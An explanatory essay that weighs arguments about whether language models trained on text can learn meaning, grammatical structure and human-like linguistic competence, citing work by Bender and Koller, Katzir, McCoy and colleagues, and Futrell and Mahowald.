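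As a model performs better, it can become more like people on one measure and less like them on another. For words that follow "few", larger models matched people's judgments less closely but their immediate brain responses more closely. A model that predicts rare names well may fit people's eye movements poorly but still closely match their interpretations of a sentence.

If too much memory causes the poor fit to reading times, restricting a model's memory should improve it. Michaelov and Levy list several experiments in which it did. The researchers variously shortened the text the model could look back at, reduced its memory capacity or made it favour recent words. These changes remove information that would help a model predict the next word, yet they make its surprisal a better predictor of people's reading times.

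## Are there gaps that no amount of text could close?

Some critics argue, on grounds other than test scores, that a system that learns from text must lack something that speakers have, however much text it is trained on. Researchers can test such an argument if it implies that models will keep making a particular mistake. Otherwise, the argument is only about what we should count as language or understanding.

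### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

The best-known argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. "Meaning" is the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

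1. Meaning relates language to something outside it.
2. A model that trains only on text has access only to the language.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation by studying one side of it.
4. So the model cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies without seeing what the messages are about. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Small talk goes well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

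As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up for models trained on the web. A current chatbot can suggest what to do with the sticks. The octopus had read only two people's messages, while the chatbot has read many descriptions of bears by people who had seen them. The third premise is the weak one, because text carries a lot of information about the world it describes. If enough writers mention bears climbing trees, a reader who has never seen a bear can work out that a tree is a poor place to hide from one.

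The argument may still be right that the chatbot means nothing by "bear". Dentella and colleagues take this view, writing that words are "semantically impenetrable black boxes" to models. They link the problem to hallucinations, including cases where a model rejects a sentence that makes perfect sense. That failure would be observable, but it could have many other causes, and GPT-5 got every item right on their own comprehension test. They also describe ChatGPT-4 as multimodal (able to handle images as well as text), so its errors are not good evidence about systems that learn from text alone.

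Philosophers have questioned the second premise. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask us to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing about anyone. But when Luke, a logic student who has read the same sentence, texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, because the proof was Gödel's.

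Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on the word's history and on other speakers, not only on what the speaker knows. If Luke has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about him is actually true of Gödel, his word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms.

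A model's training text has the same kind of history, so it is more than bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer. One objection is that a speaker must intend to refer to Peano. They reply that if this means intending to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, then Luke would be referring to Gödel rather than Peano.

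This reply answers only part of the original argument, because Bender and Koller's claim was about learning, and Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a word could refer to something without the model having learned the connection. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that inheriting a history of use may explain how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but leaves something out. It also discusses how a word's meaning may depend partly on its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text.

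When a model makes up a name, it cannot inherit the name's reference from human writers. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this the novel reference problem. Suppose a coding agent creates a file, calls it "harvest-7" and later reports that harvest-7 is damaged. No human writer gave that name to that file, which is a problem for the view that models, like libraries, pass on what people wrote and refer to nothing themselves.

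The model would give the same answers whichever side is right about reference, so this part of the dispute is only about what counts as language. The argument also applies only to systems that learn from text alone. Futrell and Mahowald point out that many models now take in images and other inputs, which a network can represent in the same way as words. Pictures would not fully satisfy Bender and Koller, because a photograph of a bear does not show what a speaker intends. Futrell and Mahowald agree that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, without any goals in communicating. They expect that feedback from people, interaction between models and work as agents will help. If they are right, more text would not close this gap, but other kinds of training might.

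### Can a system trained on strings represent structure?

Another argument concerns grammar. In "the dog that chased the cats", one phrase sits inside another, and many linguists regard this hierarchy as the core of human language. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues argue that the mind has a system for building such structures, while language models only analyse strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reconstruct the reasoning behind this and similar objections:

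1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models learn the statistics of strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics are not enough to describe grammar.
4. So language models do not model language.

They reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. The failures Chomsky pointed out were in simple statistical models, such as those that count short sequences of words. A model that counts four-word sequences can't use "keys" to choose "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are", because the two words are at opposite ends of a five-word sequence. A neural network has no such limit. Learning from text also doesn't mean a model can represent only text, just as children who learn language from sounds can represent more than sounds.

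A system can be both probabilistic and recursive, although Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the two. Recursion is the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind. Suppose a noun phrase is "the dog" 90% of the time, and "the dog that chased" followed by another noun phrase 10% of the time. "The dog" then has a probability of 0.9, "the dog that chased the dog" has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the next longer phrase has 0.009. The rule can produce phrases of any depth and assigns each one a probability.

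Some linguists who claimed that statistical learners cannot handle structure predicted specific failures. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports that Berwick and colleagues doubted in 2011 that recurrent networks could do much better than counts of word pairs. In 2015, Everaert and colleagues claimed that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the necessary structure. Networks had begun to handle long-distance agreement by 2016, and later ones also handled nested clauses and many questions in which a word has moved to the front.

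Murphy and colleagues still hold that models do not infer grammar as people do. They cite errors by o3-mini, but those errors could have other explanations. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models sometimes analyse a sentence wrongly and do not always generalise as people would. Correct answers cannot settle whether models infer grammar as people do, because a network might reach them without using grammatical structure.

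### Looking for symbols inside a network

A network represents a sentence as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. If it just added up one vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. To distinguish the two sentences, it has to record which word plays which role.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks do this by combining a vector f for each word with a vector r for its role:

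representation = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. In the simplest case, the grid has a row for each word and a column for each role. "Cats chase dogs" puts a 1 in the "cats" row under "subject" and another in the "dogs" row under "object", while "dogs chase cats" puts the 1s in the other two squares. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so a network could use this scheme without it being visible in the raw numbers.

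The researchers fitted this formula to a network's real vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's output and let the network continue. The main test used GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. The model did arithmetic and logic problems, predicted what short programs would return, and rewrote sentences in the passive, as questions or in the present tense. With the substituted vectors, its average accuracy on each task was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy.

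The formula also let the researchers edit a single part of a sentence. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time. When the researchers moved a whole relative clause from a singular object to a plural subject, the verb inside the clause had to become plural too, and the edits still worked 95.8% of the time. Edits that followed only word order, not sentence structure, had low success rates.

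This is strong evidence against the idea that a network trained on strings can represent only strings. However, the structure was not always the kind linguists would expect. In seven models, the researchers studied the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, which holds much of the information about the preceding words. Roles based on each word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted these vectors better than grammatical roles did.

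The symbols are also imprecise. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from the full-stop vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the real vectors, but 96% from the tidier versions produced by the formula. They conclude that networks come close to a symbol system without fully implementing one. They think more training and larger networks, among other things, might bring networks closer, but they did not compare models of different sizes.

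Bolhuis and colleagues could still object that none of this shows an operation for building structures. McCoy and colleagues describe the finished representation and say they are not trying to explain how the network produces it. Their roles were also a fixed list of labels that they chose themselves, such as "adjective describing the object". The formula can handle recursively nested structures, but they left that for later work.

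One known weakness looks like the result of a missing operation. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on text where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A person who learns a new noun can use it in either position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in training. In that case, more text would make such failures rarer by supplying more combinations, but a model could still fail on new ones.

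### Would a successful model explain human language?

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He proposed that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of how people know language, and better ones than generative linguists have produced. Generative linguists describe grammar with formal rules and think children are born with some of what they need to learn it. Piantadosi argued that models remove a main reason for believing this, because they learn from text without a built-in grammar.

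Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, replied with a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument:

1. Children learn some rules of grammar from too little evidence to single out the right ones.
2. They must therefore be predisposed towards those rules.
3. Models fail to learn the same rules from as much text or more.
4. So models lack the predispositions that children have.

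His example is a pattern that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. We can say "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about", where both parts have a gap that "the person" fills. We cannot say "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about his idea", because only the first part has a gap. Given slightly longer versions in April 2023, GPT-4 preferred the ungrammatical one. Katzir and colleagues had earlier found that four other models also failed on this pattern.

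Katzir adds that his conclusion would stand even if a larger model learned the pattern from more text. He accepts that a suitable learner could acquire such rules from enough data, but argues that models and children learn different things from a similar amount. He therefore predicts observable failures in models trained on about as much language as a child hears, and a larger model could match people on every test without contradicting him.

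The evidence on that prediction is mixed. With more text, the small models trained by Yang and colleagues improved on "himself" and "herself" but not on questions. Ahuja and colleagues got networks to prefer the human rule for questions just by changing the training objective. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that learners need predispositions, but that these may be mild preferences useful for many tasks rather than strict rules of grammar.

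They also warn against treating the faults of current models as permanent. In 1988, Pinker and Prince criticised an early neural network that formed English past tenses, largely because of the odd way it encoded sounds. The criticism was right, but later networks stopped using that encoding.

Katzir himself has since co-written *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which suggests treating the models as stand-ins for learners with few built-in assumptions about language. Researchers can then ask whether such a learner would acquire a particular pattern from a particular collection of text, and so test the third premise one construction at a time.

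Dentella and colleagues point to an even harder case, in which children have no complete language to learn from. Pidgins, makeshift languages that develop between groups with no common language, can grow into creoles, which have full grammars. New sign languages, such as Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, have also arisen spontaneously. A fair comparison would require training a model on something like a pidgin and checking whether the model's output was grammatically more regular than its training text. Dentella and colleagues did not test this.

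Katzir also argues from what languages have in common. Whether "most boys smoke" is true depends only on the boys, and words like "every" follow the same pattern. No known language has a word "gleeb" for which "gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers, though "boys outnumber smokers" expresses the idea easily. Katzir says that models have no bias that would explain this and that scaling would not give them one. If so, a model should learn "gleeb" as easily as "most", but he reports no experiment testing this. The work on impossible languages suggests that networks do have some biases, though not always human ones.

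Other critics think that even a completely successful model would be uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald describe this objection as comparing neural networks to the epicycles that Ptolemy used to predict the paths of the planets. With enough circles moving on other circles, an astronomer could reproduce any path without learning why planets move as they do. This objection does not imply that models will fail. It would be convincing if networks learned every pattern equally easily, but they learn some much more easily than others. Studying which ones could help explain how anyone learns a language.

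### Knowing a rule and following it

Katzir's most testable claim is that language models lack the human gap between competence and performance. People struggle with nested clauses because they run out of memory, and they often recover when they have more time. He argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so extra time does not help it. When he asked GPT-3.5 about "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", it answered that the sentence was nonsensical, and it gave the same answer after he told it to think longer.

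Results from reasoning models have since shown that this is not true of all language models. GPT-5, for example, did far better on garden-path sentences when it reasoned for longer. The result gives researchers a reason to distinguish a model's knowledge from its performance on one occasion, though the model's limits may still differ from those of human memory.

Katzir also says that models cannot separate what is grammatical from what is likely. He gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", which is more common but does not agree with "duck".

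Futrell and Mahowald agree that probability is not the same as grammaticality. But word frequency, length and plausibility affect human judgments too, and linguists still infer a grammar from those judgments by comparing carefully matched sentences.

Katzir allows that later models may do better on examples like the duck, but says they would still lack the distinction. If no answer a model gives could count against this claim, it is only about how to describe a model. Evidence from inside the network, such as the probes that identified grammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did, can still bear on it.

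Katzir's last example uses strings of letters instead of English. He showed GPT-4 strings such as "aabbbccddd", which have as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. When asked to complete "aaaaabbc", it should have written "aaaaabbcccccdd", but it got the counts wrong and added e's. He blames the usual way of training networks, in which each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. He and his colleagues instead trained small networks to find the shortest overall description of the data, and these networks solved patterns that ordinarily trained ones had not.

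If he is right, a different training method would help but more text would not. More recent results make it less likely that he is right. Linguistics olympiad problems also require finding exact rules from a handful of examples, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored above the gold-medal threshold on new problems.

### Do tests for people work on models?

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to the tests themselves, many of which linguists designed to reveal human competence. They argue that models learn language differently from humans, much as airplanes fly differently from birds, and do not have competence in the human sense. Test results, good or bad, therefore cannot reveal how much of it models have. Callegari and Simonsen would still use tests that measure performance.

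This argument does not imply that models will make any particular error. If it is right, neither high scores nor the mistakes that Dentella and colleagues found show whether models have a human grammar. The same caution would apply to research by the linguist Gašper Beguš, in which chatbots analysed sentences like a trained linguist, according to Jason Pohl of the University of California, Berkeley. Those analyses are a useful measure of what chatbots can do, but they need not mean that chatbots use grammar as speakers do.

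The argument is somewhat circular, though. Researchers want to find out whether models have anything like human competence, so they cannot assume the answer when choosing their tests. Futrell and Mahowald argue that with enough data on performance, researchers can infer an underlying structure in a network just as they do in a person. Researchers can also change the network directly, as McCoy and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

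Studying a different mechanism can still be useful. Futrell and Mahowald imagine dolphin scientists who study how animals catch prey and suddenly get access to sharks. Dolphins use echoes and sharks sense electricity, but the scientists would learn which parts of the dolphins' method are necessary for catching prey.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) argues that many tests are also wrong about people, because they assume that speakers apply general symbolic rules. According to the paper, speakers instead combine flexible patterns that depend on frequency, context and purpose. If so, a model that handles a pattern better in some contexts than in others may be more like a person than one that applies a rule uniformly.

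In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues proposed a different division, between formal and functional ability. Formal ability is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as which verb form goes with "dog". Functional ability is using language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. The human brain handles the two largely separately, and some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues argued that learning to predict text gives models much more formal ability than functional ability.

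This does predict observable failures, and many models have shown them. Models trained on a child-sized amount of text learn a good deal of grammar but score only a little above chance on everyday knowledge. Reasoning and post-training have since greatly improved functional ability, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These gains fit the view that predicting text was not enough, but they also make it hard to regard the functional gap as permanent.

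The division also helps us interpret mistakes. If a chatbot gets the question about Donna and Molly wrong because it assumes Donna kissed Molly back, better grammar would not change its answer.
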